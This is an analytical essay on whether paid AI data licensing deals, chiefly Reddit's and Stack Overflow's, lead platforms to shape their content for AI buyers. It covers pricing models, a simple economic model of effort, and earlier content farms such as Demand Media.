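# Paid data licensing and whether it leads platforms to shape content for AI training

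## What platforms sell to AI developers and how shaping could be recognised

In an AI data licensing deal, an AI developer pays a platform or publisher for the right to use its content in AI systems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text. For years developers copied much of that text from the open web without paying, but since 2023 many of the sites that hold it have asked for money.

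Much of the public record concerns Reddit and Stack Overflow. Reddit is a discussion site with more than 100,000 active communities, called subreddits, which volunteers moderate. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers and the best-known site in the Stack Exchange network. Unpaid contributors write almost everything on both sites.

A platform that earns part of its income from AI developers might start choosing what to allow, rank, reward and keep partly according to what makes good training material. It might also sell the content it already has without changing how it operates, so a signed contract is not enough to show that a platform is shaping content for AI training.

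### What changes hands

The most obvious product a platform can sell is its archive. Reddit held over a billion posts and 16 billion comments at the end of 2023, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft of the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. But developers already had copies of much of this. Google said in *An expanded partnership with Reddit*, its announcement of the deal, that the contract did not change its use of publicly crawlable pages, for training or anything else. So Google was presumably paying for something beyond the old posts.

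Part of what platforms sell to AI developers is a live feed of new posts. The buyer connects through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another, and receives posts as people write them. Reddit told prospective investors that it expected developers to keep updating their models as its content refreshed. Stack Overflow advertised its product as a subscription with "continuous access" to its data. The value of a feed depends on what people post next, so the seller has a reason to care about future contributions, whereas the seller of a finished archive only needs to preserve it.

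Buyers also get structured labels, which are the votes, tags and other marks that people leave on each other's writing. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange knowledge is for everyone (and now available on Snowflake Marketplace)* (2025) describes a data package offered on a marketplace run by the cloud company Snowflake. The package covered about 150 sites and included questions, answers, comments, tags and votes, plus metadata meant as a guide to quality. One copy of the Stack Overflow database, which Ozar made available in *Updated, Larger Stack Overflow Demo Database*, held about 60 million posts and 239 million votes, or about four votes per post. These votes give developers millions of human judgements about which answer was better, in close to the form that some training methods need.

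The last item platforms sell is legal permission, which is separate from the data, so an AI laboratory would need to pay to use a file that a hobbyist could hold for free. Reddit's standard terms forbid commercial use of anything fetched through its API unless Reddit approves, TechSpot reported. Since July 2024, anyone downloading Stack Exchange's archive from the company has had to agree not to train a language model on it, according to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*.

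It is less clear what Stack Overflow's permission consists of. Contributors own their posts and release them under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse the text if they credit its source. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Will Charge AI Giants For Training Data*, a long extract from a 2023 Wired report, chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar argues that AI developers breach this licence because they cannot credit every person whose answers trained a model. Some commenters objected that, if he is right, paying Stack Overflow would not fix the breach, because the licence does not let the company waive credit owed to its users. Another pointed out that the company can still refuse anyone access to its servers. The product therefore seems better described as access on agreed terms, presumably with some protection from a dispute with Stack Overflow.

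### Training use and retrieval use

Developers can use licensed content for training or for retrieval. In training, they use it to adjust a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so it affects everything the model later writes. In retrieval, the system fetches the content when a user asks a question and can quote or summarise it in that one answer.

In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, such as whether it answers in a helpful format or admits that it does not know. Question-and-answer sites can supply text for both stages. Stack Overflow published tests in which further training on its data raised the share of "perfect" answers from 14% to 32% for the model MPT 30B and from 37% to 55% for Code Llama 34B. The company built its 1,000 test questions partly from Stack Exchange, which probably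 inflates the gains, and both models are now old. Still, the gains show why a developer would pay for this kind of text in particular.

Many deals cover both training on content and showing it to users. Google described signals that would help it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit's content. The joint announcement by Reddit and OpenAI (2024) focuses on retrieval, with Reddit posts appearing in ChatGPT, "especially on recent topics". Ten days earlier, Stack Overflow (2024) announced that OpenAI would use its community's content and feedback to improve models, and would also show its answers in ChatGPT with attribution.

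The two uses reward sellers for different things. In training, a single post is one among billions, and it is hard to trace a model's output back to it. Buyers therefore tend to pay for the collection as a whole. AI labs, for example, pay a blanket fee to train on Stack Overflow's public data, according to the 2025 news report *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider*. A seller can raise a collection's value only in broad ways, by keeping it large, fresh, human-written and well labelled.

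In retrieval, the system fetches a particular page at a particular moment and often shows a link to it, so the fetches can be counted. If money or visibility increases with that count, a platform gains by making individual pages easier to find and quote, and so does anyone who posts there to promote something. Website owners have long had much the same relationship with search engines. Retrieval can also reduce the seller's traffic, because a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never open the page. Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) describes Reddit debating whether to renew its Google contract because AI search was taking its traffic.

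Harm from bad content is also harder to undo after training than after retrieval. When a system fetches a planted or distorted page, the page spoils the answers that draw on it, but the damage mostly ends once someone corrects the page or the system stops fetching it. A developer cannot simply delete a page from a model that has already trained on it. The two uses can also overlap, since a page written to be fetched this year may end up in next year's training data.

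### The first deals

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would introduce a paid tier of its API, under rules taking effect that June (Gordon, 2023, *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data*). Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the New York Times that Reddit did not need to give the value of its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Stack Overflow announced its own plan to charge within days, and Chandrasekar said the company was "very supportive of Reddit's approach".

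In January 2024 Reddit signed licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million over two to three years, according to Reddit's share-offering documents, as reported by Fortune (2024). In February it announced its deal with Google. Stack Overflow launched its paid API around the start of March, with Google as a user, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow To Charge LLM Developers For Access To Its Coding Content*. Both sites signed deals with OpenAI in May.

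Forums, image libraries and publishers seem to have noticed the demand from AI developers at roughly the same time, although some image libraries and publishers signed later than the forums. The image library Shutterstock already had a licence with OpenAI by about May 2023, while its competitor Getty was suing another developer, Stability AI, according to Website Planet's *Stack Overflow, Reddit and More To Charge for Data* (2023). The German publisher Axel Springer reached its agreement with OpenAI in 2023, before Reddit had signed anything; the Financial Times and the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith followed in the spring of 2024, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes deal to put Reddit posts in ChatGPT*.

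By 2026 investors expected more licensing deals. Reddit's shares fell 21% that summer, their worst drop ever, after the company reported fast-growing sales but no new deals (The Straits Times, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, 2026). Reddit's management therefore has a strong reason to look attractive to AI buyers, whatever licensing earns now.

### Access, supply and form

The claim that money from AI developers is changing platforms can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

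People who say that platforms shape content for AI training may mean that a platform changes who can reach its content. For example, MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported that Reddit planned to retire its RSS feeds (simple machine-readable lists of new posts) in November 2026 and its older public data API in March 2027. Reddit would still honour existing agreements. Such a change can leave the posts themselves as they were, but it affects which companies can build on Reddit. In 2023, the newsletter article *Data Does Not Want to Be Free* raised the concern that charges would favour a handful of wealthy developers.

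A stronger claim, about supply, is that the platform changes which content exists and survives by banning one kind of post, paying for another, deleting material or refusing to delete it. After the OpenAI deal, some Stack Overflow users tried to deface or rewrite their old answers in protest. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Your Community Selling You Out to AI?*, one of them, identified as Ben, reported a seven-day suspension, and the site restored the original answers against Ben's wishes. The deal clearly set off this episode, but it may not explain the site's response, because a site that exists to hold working answers has its own reasons to undo defacement.

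Finally, a platform may change the form of its content but keep the same information, by adding summaries, tags or standard fields, or by using a layout that software can read more easily. In *Knowledge-as-a-service*, an essay on its business model, Stack Overflow predicts success for businesses that can "structure their content for consumption at scale". This is a very direct statement of strategic intent, but it does not identify any page that Stack Overflow restructured.

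Changes in access are by far the easiest to document, because companies announce them and outsiders run into them. Showing that a platform shapes content, meaning that it alters the material itself for paying customers, requires evidence about the material's supply or form.

### A test for shaping

Platforms change their rules often, and most of those changes would have happened without AI. A change counts as evidence that a platform is shaping content for data buyers if it meets all four of these conditions: the timing fits that explanation, the platform says this was its motive, the change serves buyers more than readers, and the platform would not have made it anyway because of advertising, search traffic, spam or regulation.

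Timing is the easiest condition to meet, so it is the least informative. The change should come after the platform began looking for buyers, which for Reddit and Stack Overflow means spring 2023, well before the big contracts. But ChatGPT had come out only months earlier, and del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) were already studying how its release had changed activity on Stack Overflow, out of concern that people would ask a model their questions privately instead of posting them publicly. A new rule from that period could as easily be a response to lost visitors as to data buyers.

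A platform's stated motives can help in recognising shaping, but they should be treated with caution. Reddit's announcement of its 2023 charges gave only a "sustainable, healthy ecosystem around data" as the reason, while Huffman talked about AI companies. Gordon also relayed the public account of a developer of an app for reading Reddit, who cited calls with staff and gave two more reasons, the cost of running servers and the opportunity cost of people not using Reddit's official app. These reasons could all be true. Reddit was also preparing to sell shares, and a company in that position gains by presenting itself as a data business.

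Data buyers and readers mostly want the same things, such as accurate answers and no spam, so many changes that serve buyers may have been made for readers. Changes that readers cannot see, or that make the site worse for them, are better evidence of shaping for AI training.

The hardest part of recognising shaping is ruling out other explanations, and the biggest of these is advertising. Reddit's *Revenue* (2026), a note in its annual accounts, shows that the company earned nearly fifteen times as much from advertising in 2025 as from everything else, including licensing. Lively human conversation helps sell advertising as well as data. OpenAI became a Reddit advertiser as part of its licensing deal, so it now pays for both. Search traffic is another possible explanation. According to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025), a change to Google's ranking helped raise Reddit's readership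 from 132 million to 346 million between August 2023 and April 2024. Reddit was signing its first licensing contracts in the same months. The US Federal Trade Commission was also looking into Reddit's licensing plans by March 2024, as reported in The Record's *FTC investigating Reddit plan to sell user content for AI model training*, so a privacy rule introduced after that date might owe more to the Commission than to any buyer.

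Requiring all four conditions makes the test strict. It will miss shaping that a platform does not disclose, which is a real drawback because most contracts are confidential. A looser test would count too much, including nearly every rule change since 2023.

In an invented example, a gardening forum licenses its posts to an AI developer in March. In June, it bans answers written by chatbots and asks members to open each answer with a one-sentence summary. It also starts sending members a form a month after they receive advice, asking whether the advice worked, and passes the replies to the developer without showing them on the site. In a letter to shareholders, the forum's owner says the forum made these changes because its AI customer asked for better data.

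The timing fits for all three changes, and the letter supplies the motive. The ban still fails the test, because chatbot spam annoys readers and forums with nothing to license also ban it. The summaries are harder to judge. They would suit a model, but they also suit hurried readers and search engines that display short extracts, so the forum could easily have asked for them without a deal. The follow-up form passes, because readers never see the replies and the form does nothing for advertising, search traffic, spam control or legal compliance. It would no longer pass if a competing forum with no licensing deal were found to send the same form to learn which of its members gave reliable advice, because the developer's money would then not be needed to explain it.

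## How payment terms decide what a platform is rewarded for

A licensing deal gives a platform a financial reason to change its content only if the change raises or protects the platform's expected income. The size of the contract therefore matters less than how the payment changes when the content improves. Suppose someone on Reddit posts clear instructions for fixing a common boiler fault. Depending on the contract, an AI developer might pay Reddit nothing extra for that post, a fraction of a cent each time a chatbot fetches it, or a slightly higher price for the whole site two years later.

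Most of these contracts are confidential, so outsiders learn about prices from company accounts, news reports with unnamed sources, and trade newsletters. One newsletter article, *Reddit’s New AI Licensing Deal Shows How Content Co.s Get Paid Next* (Kelly, 2025), describes a move from flat fees to usage-based payment and then to "dynamic" pricing.

### Flat fees

Under a flat fee, the developer pays a fixed sum for access over a fixed period. Most deals from 2023 and 2024 seem to have worked mainly this way. Kelly puts OpenAI's and Google's payments at $5 million to $60 million a year per seller, with sellers including Axel Springer, the Associated Press, Shutterstock and Reddit. The blanket fees that AI labs pay to train on Stack Overflow's public data are also flat fees.

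A platform with a fixed-fee contract earns nothing extra from the developer for additional useful posts until renewal. It could also let quality slip for a year without losing any of the fee, unless the contract sets minimum standards for the feed. Some contracts may well do so, but a minimum standard only gives the platform a reason to meet it.

A flat fee can still affect which content exists, because it changes what a platform can afford. A licence might keep a struggling forum open, and its members would then go on writing posts that would otherwise not exist. But the fee would be the same whatever they posted, so the forum's owner would still decide what to encourage based on readers and advertisers.

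Some contracts that look flat also have a variable part. People Inc., the publisher formerly called Dotdash Meredith, reportedly got a guaranteed minimum of $16 million from OpenAI. Informa, a British publishing and events company, got $10 million upfront from Microsoft for "initial data access". If usage payments come on top of a guaranteed minimum, the publisher earns more with every use. If the minimum is an advance on usage payments, the publisher earns nothing extra until those payments add up to more than the advance. At a hypothetical rate of one cent per use, a $16 million advance would cover the first 1.6 billion uses, and a publisher far below that number would have the same incentives as under a flat fee.

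### What licensing earns Reddit

Reddit is the best evidence of how much this money matters to a large platform. Its 2024 share-offering filing listed $203.0 million of licensing contracts, which works out to between $68 million and $102 million a year. That excludes OpenAI, which signed later. Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year.

Each quarter, Reddit reports licensing only as part of "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising and also includes subscriptions to Reddit Premium, the paid, ad-free version of the site. In the third quarter of 2026, other revenue was $48 million and advertising revenue was $847 million, according to Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*. Licensing therefore made up at most about 5% of Reddit's revenue that quarter.

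The share was higher in early 2025. The table below uses Reddit's third-quarter results for that year (Reddit, 2025) and later figures from Rijo (2026), *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*. Entries marked "about" are calculated from Rijo's totals and growth rates and could be off by a few million dollars.

| Quarter | Advertising ($m) | Other revenue ($m) | Other revenue as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
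| Q1 2025 | about 359 | about 34 | about 9% |
| Q2 2025 | about 465 | about 35 | about 7% |
| Q3 2025 | 549 | 36 | 6% |
| Q4 2025 | 690 | about 36 | 5% |
| Q1 2026 | 625 | about 39 | about 6% |
| Q2 2026 | 762 | 43 | 5% |
| Q3 2026 | 847 | 48 | 5% |

The share fell because advertising revenue more than doubled, while other revenue grew by about 40%. Other revenue hardly moved during 2025, as one would expect if most of it came from fixed payments. By the third quarter of 2026 it had risen by about a third, even though investors were complaining about the lack of new AI deals. The rise might have come from increases already written into the contracts, smaller data customers or subscriptions. Reddit's published totals do not separate these.

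Reddit's advertising revenue grew by $85 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, more than Google reportedly pays it in a year. Google's $60 million is about 2% of Reddit's $3.09 billion in revenue over the last four quarters. If a change doubled Google's payment but cost Reddit 3% of its advertising revenue, Reddit would lose money overall. Licensing probably makes up a larger share of Reddit's profit than of its revenue, because selling the same data again costs little, but only a very large difference in margins would reverse that comparison.

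So the current payments give Reddit little reason to please AI developers in ways that make the site worse for readers. But the payments could grow, and Reddit has been trying to change the terms as well as the amount.

### Payment by use

With usage-based payment, an AI developer pays according to how often its system uses the content. Kelly lists several companies that now track this use or charge for it. TollBit lets publishers charge AI agents for each access or retrieval. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, lets them demand payment each time a crawler requests a page. ProRata.ai tracks how often AI outputs attribute something to a publisher and shares revenue accordingly. The answer engine Perplexity committed to a $42.5 million revenue share. Publishers earn money when people visit their sites through Perplexity's Comet browser, when their content appears in a Comet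 search, and when Comet's assistant uses it to complete a task.

Under per-use payment, each additional useful post earns the platform the price per use times the number of extra uses it generates. Kelly illustrates this with an invented price of $0.002 for each call that pulls live Reddit content. At that price, a post that a chatbot fetched a thousand times would earn Reddit $2. Most posts would earn nothing, because Reddit holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, and AI systems will presumably fetch only a small part of them.

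Even a popular post may add little to the total. If Reddit already has a good answer about the boiler, a second one may just take fetches from the first. The platform earns extra money when a post answers a question for which the chatbot would otherwise have gone to another site or found nothing. A platform paid by use should therefore want posts about new products, recent events and problems that nobody has written about. Many readers want these too, so this incentive could be fairly healthy.

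However, the publisher's incentives depend heavily on what is counted. A publisher paid per crawl earns money whether or not the page is useful, and could earn more by splitting one long boiler repair guide into ten pages. Payment per attribution favours writing that a system can easily quote and credit. If the publisher earns money only when a person clicks through, it might do better by leaving an important detail out of the part a chatbot is likely to summarise. None of these counts measures whether the reader managed to fix the boiler.

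The developer can also respond to the price, because it controls which pages its software fetches. It can store a copy, use a cheaper source or have the model answer from its existing knowledge. A platform that charges twice as much per fetch might end up with half as many fetches. When publishers share a fixed pool of money instead of receiving a fixed price per use, paying one publisher more leaves less for the others.

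Payment by use suits retrieval much better than training because it depends on counting fetches. Retrieval also seems to be a growing part of new deals. Kelly found no mention of training in five of the six OpenAI deals announced most recently at the time, and says this is because the models are already well trained and mainly need fresh information. That may be right, but announcements are weak evidence of what contracts contain, and developers facing copyright suits over training have a legal reason not to advertise it.

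### The dynamic pricing proposal

In September 2025, Reddit was in early talks with Google about a new agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). Reddit wanted closer integration with Google's AI products and a way to get some of Google's visitors to post on Reddit. It also planned to discuss dynamic pricing with both Google and OpenAI, under which Reddit could "be paid more as it becomes more vital to AI answers", in Bloomberg's words as Kelly quotes them.

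Reddit had some grounds for asking. Profound, a company that tracks which sources AI systems cite, ranked Reddit first, with three times as many citations as Wikipedia. On an earnings call that July, Huffman said that "every variable has changed" since the first deals and called the collection "more distinct, more essential".

How much one more useful post would earn depends on how the contract measures "vital", and Reddit has not published a formula. Kelly illustrates this with a few hypothetical terms. In one, the developer pays 1.5 times as much for training data if Reddit's data raises scores on standard tests by more than 10%. In another, the price each time Google's Gemini shows a Reddit thread rises from half a cent to perhaps a cent once 30% of Gemini's gaming answers cite Reddit.

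Thresholds like these would create uneven incentives. If Reddit appeared in 10% of gaming answers, one more useful gaming post would earn only the ordinary rate. At 29.9%, a small increase could double the price of every citation, including citations of years-old posts. Reddit would then have a strong reason to promote gaming discussion until it was safely past 30%, and much less reason afterward. A price that rose smoothly with Reddit's share of answers would avoid this jump. A single post would still hardly affect that share, but a change to sitewide rules or layout might.

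Reddit's share of AI answers can also rise without any improvement on Reddit, such as when a competing forum closes or blocks AI crawlers. The share also depends on Google, which decides how its own systems select sources. If heavy use of Reddit made each citation more expensive, Google would have a reason to spread its citations more widely.

Test scores would be closer to a measure of quality, and Kelly presents the idea as paying for quality. But they would be hard to use in a contract. To find out what Reddit's data added, the developer would have to compare models trained with and without it, which is expensive for large models, and Reddit would have to trust the result. The tests would also favour posts that resemble test questions. Contracts therefore seem more likely to rely on citation counts, which show how often a system cited Reddit but not whether the posts were correct.

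As of June 2026, Reddit had not announced a contract with dynamic payments. Its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told AdExchanger in *Reddit Is Training The Robots* that "we've not publicly committed to any model or model change". She added that when Reddit signed its 2024 deals, it did not know what share of AI citations it would supply. Unless Reddit has an undisclosed agreement, the changes it made before that summer were not responses to dynamic payments, though it could have made some of them hoping to win such payments later.

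### Bargaining over renewal

A platform that sells its data for a flat fee can earn more for better content only when it renews the contract. The new price depends on how well each side could manage without a deal.

Let V be the value to the developer of licensed access, and W the value of what it could get without a licence, for example from public pages or other sites. Let C be what the deal costs the platform, mainly in readers who get their answers elsewhere. With a fee F, the developer gains V − W − F from signing and the platform gains F − C. If they split the total gain equally, which is a common assumption in bargaining theory, then

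F = (V − W + C)/2.

With invented values of V = 100, W = 40 and C = 0, all in millions of dollars, the fee is 30. If contributors write better posts, V rises by 10. The fee then rises to 35 if only licensed buyers can get those posts, but stays at 30 if anyone can read them on the public web, because W also rises by 10. Closing some of the public pages, so that W falls to 20, would raise the original fee to 40 even if no posts improved.

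Renewal bargaining can reward a platform more for restricting access than for improving what people write. Reddit's behaviour in 2026 is consistent with this. Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) reports that in October Huffman outlined a plan to require sign-ins for most content to deter scraping. But Huffman also told Fischer that the change would improve the user experience and help the advertising business, and either could have been reason enough.

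The dispute with Google became public in July 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit was considering cutting off Google's access to its content for AI training. eMarketer's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* summarises the report. The main complaint was about traffic lost to AI Overviews, the summaries Google places in its search results. The subheading of Bell (2026), *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*, quotes Huffman as saying that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit." Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group, said the summaries had cut publishers' traffic from Google by as much as 25%, a claim Google disputes.

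By a rough estimate, Reddit would lose more than Google pays for its licence if AI answers reduced revenue from logged-out web visitors by much more than a tenth. Huffman told Fischer that more than 80% of Reddit's monetisation comes from its app and logged-in users. That leaves less than 20% for everyone else, or at most about $585 million of the $2.9 billion in advertising that Reddit sold over the last four quarters. Google's $60 million is about a tenth of that $585 million. The estimate probably understates the damage, because some people who first arrive from a search later open an account.

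Losses on that scale are plausible. In October 2026, visits from search engines were falling by an average of more than a million a week, according to Reuters. Reddit warned that its total daily users, then about 130 million, could drop by a low double-digit percentage.

But ending the licence might not bring those readers back. Google said in 2024 that the contract did not change how it used publicly crawlable pages, so it might continue summarising Reddit without a licence. To stop that, Reddit might also have to hide pages from Google's crawler and lose more of the search visitors it still gets. Under the formula, lost readers strengthen Reddit's case for a higher fee only to the extent that refusing the deal would prevent the loss.

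StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026) argues that human-written posts are becoming more valuable as AI-generated text spreads, and that Google would want to keep them from its competitors. Keeping them from competitors would require an exclusive contract, but Reddit's 2024 deals were not exclusive, since it licensed its content to both Google and OpenAI.

The two companies had not announced a new contract when Reddit published its results on 29 October 2026, thirteen months after Bloomberg reported the early talks. Fischer's account of those results mentions the 2024 Google deal but no successor. Reddit intends to keep licensing its content and to use the agreements to set terms for scraping, so it does not seem to be leaving the market. Time may be short, though, because contracts signed in January 2024 for two or three years would end between January 2026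 and January 2027.

Investors seem to care more about the price of renewal than about the present income. Reddit's shares fell about 9% in three days after the Journal's report, although Google's payments are only about 2% of revenue. Investors may have been counting on a much larger second contract, or they may have worried about the search traffic that Reddit still gets from Google. If they were counting on a larger contract, Reddit's managers have a reason, not reflected in the revenue figures, to make the data attractive.

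A single useful post adds very little to what a platform earns from renewing a license, and that money comes late. A platform preparing to negotiate has more to gain from improving what the buyer can check, such as the average quality of a sample, the number of new posts and how often the buyer's own systems cite the site.

### A model of two kinds of effort

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) gives economists a standard way to think about workers who have several tasks and are paid unevenly for them. In their theory, if an employer ties pay closely to the parts of a job that are easy to measure, the worker neglects the parts that are hard to measure. One of their examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking as a result. For this reason, a fixed wage is better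 than a bonus for some jobs.

The full theory includes risk and an employer who designs the pay scheme. A simpler version leaves both out and asks how a platform would divide its work between readers and AI buyers, given what each pays. Let a be the effort it puts into serving readers and b the effort it puts into serving AI buyers. Its payoff before costs is

αa + βb + F.

Here α is what one more unit of effort for readers earns, mostly through advertising, and β is what one more unit of effort for AI buyers earns. F is a fixed licence fee. The cost of the two efforts together is

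½a² + ½b² + γab.

Because of the squared terms, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The number γ (between −1 and 1) describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. It is positive when doing more of one raises the cost of the other, for instance because both need the same engineers, or because extra form fields that AI buyers find useful annoy the people who post. It is negative when doing more of one lowers the cost of the other. Removing spam, for example, is a good part of the work of serving both readers and AI buyers.

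The platform does best when one more unit of either effort earns exactly what it costs. This gives two equations:

α = a + γb

β = b + γa

The first can be rewritten as a = α − γb. Putting that into the second gives β = b + γα − γ²b, and therefore

b = (β − γα)/(1 − γ²)

when this is positive. Otherwise the platform makes no effort for AI buyers, so b is zero and a equals α. The fixed fee F has dropped out. However large it is, it does not change how the platform divides its effort, which is the formal version of the point that one more post earns nothing under a flat fee.

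With α set to 1, β measures AI buyers' payments relative to readers' value. In the first case, the two kinds of work compete, with γ = 0.5. If β is 0.06, the formula gives a negative number, so b is zero. The small payment has no effect because the platform would lose more by serving readers less well than it would earn from AI buyers. The platform starts to serve AI buyers only when β passes 0.5. At β = 0.6, b is about 0.13, and effort for readers falls from 1 to about 0.93.

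Now suppose the two kinds of work help each other, with γ = −0.5. Then b is already about 0.67 when β is zero. A platform with no AI customers would still do much of what those customers want, because that work also helps it serve readers. Raising β to 0.06 increases b only to about 0.75. Someone who looked at the platform after it signed a deal might credit the AI developer with all 0.75, although the platform would have done about nine-tenths of it anyway. Changes that please AI buyers may therefore be ones the platform made for readers.

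These numbers are illustrative, and estimating the real ones for Reddit would be difficult. The 0.06 is not an estimate for Reddit, even though its other revenue is about 6% as large as its advertising revenue, because a share of revenue doesn't measure marginal return, the extra money that comes from a little more effort. A company could get half its revenue from flat fees and still have a β of zero until renewal. Another could get only 5% of its revenue from AI developers but, under a contract that paid for every fetch, earn more from a week spent on page layout than from any other project.

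Usage-based and dynamic contracts raise β during the contract, but only for work that affects the measure that sets payment. Holmström and Milgrom's warning applies most directly to these contracts, because fetches and citations are much easier to count than true or helpful answers. Paying for citations could draw effort away from accuracy even if both sides would prefer accurate posts.

The model also treats the platform as a single decision-maker that chooses its effort directly. On Reddit and Stack Overflow, unpaid contributors and volunteer moderators do most of the relevant work, while the licensing money goes to the company. The company can change the rules, rankings and tools, but contributors may respond in ways it did not intend, or stop posting.

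## What search advertising and earlier payment rules did to content

Long before AI developers paid for content, search engines gave website owners a reason to write for software as well as readers. Sites earned money when visitors who arrived from a search saw or clicked an advertisement, so some companies found out what people searched for and published cheap pages to match. Critics called these companies content farms.

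### How a content farm worked

Demand Media, a Californian company launched in 2006, was probably the best-known content farm. Its main site, eHow, published instructions for everyday tasks, and another part of the company registered domain names. In August 2010 it filed to sell shares, which made its methods and finances public. According to extracts from the filing in TheDomains' *Demand Media Files For Its IPO Today* (2010), more than 10,000 freelancers were producing over 5,700 articles and videos a day. In 2009 the company lost $22 million on revenue of $198 million, 41% of which came from advertising.

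Demand Media first recorded the searches that brought people to its own sites and licensed more search data from other firms, as the filing passages in Search Engine Land's *Demand Media’s IPO* explain. An algorithm then used the going rates for keywords to calculate what advertisers would pay to appear beside an article on each topic, according to a Wired description that Hugene (2010) quoted in *Demand Media*, a post on a webmasters' forum. The company went ahead with topics whose "predicted economic return" was above a minimum, according to its annual report for 2011, *Form 10-K*.

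The company did not publish the algorithm, but the basic calculation is a standard one. Let C be the cost of an article, R₁ the advertising revenue expected in its first year, R₂ the revenue in its second year, and so on. If the company wants a yearly return of at least r, it should commission the article when

R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + R₃/(1 + r)³ + … ≥ C.

Suppose the company expects an article on unblocking a sink to earn $10 a year for three years, and wants a return of 50% a year. Discounted at that rate, the earnings are worth $6.67 + $4.44 + $2.96, or about $14, so the writing, editing and checking together can cost no more than that. These numbers are invented, but the real fees were similar. In November 2009, Poynter put them at $15 for an article and $20 for a video.

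Once the algorithm had picked a topic, freelancers checked and edited the title. Writers claimed titles from an online list and sent in drafts. Editors reviewed the drafts for language and facts, and a program scanned them for plagiarism. Other software chose advertisements to suit the finished page. Demand Media (2010) explained in a letter to the US financial regulator that when a reader clicked on an advertisement from Google, Google gave the company a share of the advertiser's payment. The company also argued there that articles should count as assets in its accounts, because they would bring in money long after publication.

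A writer's fee at Demand Media depended on how much advertising revenue the company expected from the article, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (2011). The article's quality did not affect the fee, so a writer who spent an extra hour on research earned nothing for it. Holmström and Milgrom's model describes this kind of imbalance.

Nicholas Spangler, a newspaper reporter who had lost a job at the Miami Herald, tried the work in July 2010 and described it in Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010). On most days Spangler could choose from about 270,000 titles, which typically paid $3 to $15 each. The first article, on medicinal uses of a plant, took three hours and paid $15. Spangler spoke to no doctors for it and thought it might be wrong. After that, Spangler chose easy topics and did less research, finishing a piece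 on lawnmower recalls in about twenty minutes. Spangler earned $360 for forty-odd hours of work.

That is one person's experience, and Spangler admits to being bad at the job. The company put Spangler in touch with Hayley Harrison, one of its best writers, who had published about 7,000 pieces and could make $60 an hour. Spangler found her articles concise and easy to understand. Low fees therefore favoured people who could write acceptable articles very quickly, but did not make every article bad.

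The method seems to have been profitable for at least some articles. Those eHow published in the third quarter of 2008 had earned an internal rate of return of 58% by June 2010, according to filing figures given in *Demand Media*, a post on the blog Managing Greatness by a competitor's employee. (The internal rate of return is the value of r that makes the two sides of the formula above equal.) The post warns that Demand Media may have chosen to report its best quarter.

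Search Engine Land found clear signs of writing for search engines on an eHow page about credit cards. The page linked to two articles titled "How to Apply for a Credit Card Online" and a third titled "How to Apply Online for Credit Cards". A reader needs only one of these, but people word the search differently, and each version could attract its own visitors from Google. These articles come close to meeting all four conditions for shaping, with search engines in place of data buyers. Demand Media said it chose topics from search data, the extra versions did nothing for readers, and it is hard to think of another reason to pay for them.

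Demand Media offered to pay for several copies of the same answer, but also for answers to questions that no newspaper would have covered. Spangler wrote two drafts on how to set up a pony ride with no ponies, and the editors rejected both. Search Engine Land quotes Amit Singhal, who ran Google's ranking algorithms, as telling the Financial Times that filling an information gap was "good for the world".

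### The AOL Way

Conventional newsrooms were making similar calculations. In February 2011 Business Insider published "The AOL Way", a leaked plan from AOL, an internet company that owned TechCrunch and many other news sites. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit Notes* (2011), editors were to decide what to cover by considering traffic potential, revenue, turnaround time and editorial integrity, in that order. Staff writers were to produce five to ten stories a day.

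AOL's plan was to identify topics in high demand on search engines, then estimate a story's traffic and revenue before anyone wrote it, according to CBS News' *No Matter How Much Sausage AOL Grinds, Revenue Growth Will Be Tough*. Digital Media Wire described a chart in an AOL document that showed editors how many page views different kinds of story needed to break even. AOL wanted to raise the average from 1,500 page views per story to 7,000, according to The Next Web (2011).

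The document is good evidence of what AOL's managers wanted, but not of how far editors complied. Editors may not have had long to do so, because AOL soon bought the Huffington Post, whose founder began dropping the plan's principles, according to Adweek's *Arianna Huffington Is Completely Abandoning the "AOL Way"*.

### Google's Panda update

Google announced a large change to its ranking system on 24 February 2011 and later called it Panda. The change lowered the rankings of sites that added little value for users or copied from other sites, and it noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of searches, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). That figure does not measure how many sites lost visitors or how many visitors they lost.

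In April, Google extended Panda to everyone searching in English. It also began using data on which sites people had blocked, and covered more of the many obscure low-quality sites. Google (2011) reported that these additions affected about 2% of US queries. In August, it extended Panda to more languages, where it typically affected 6–9% of queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

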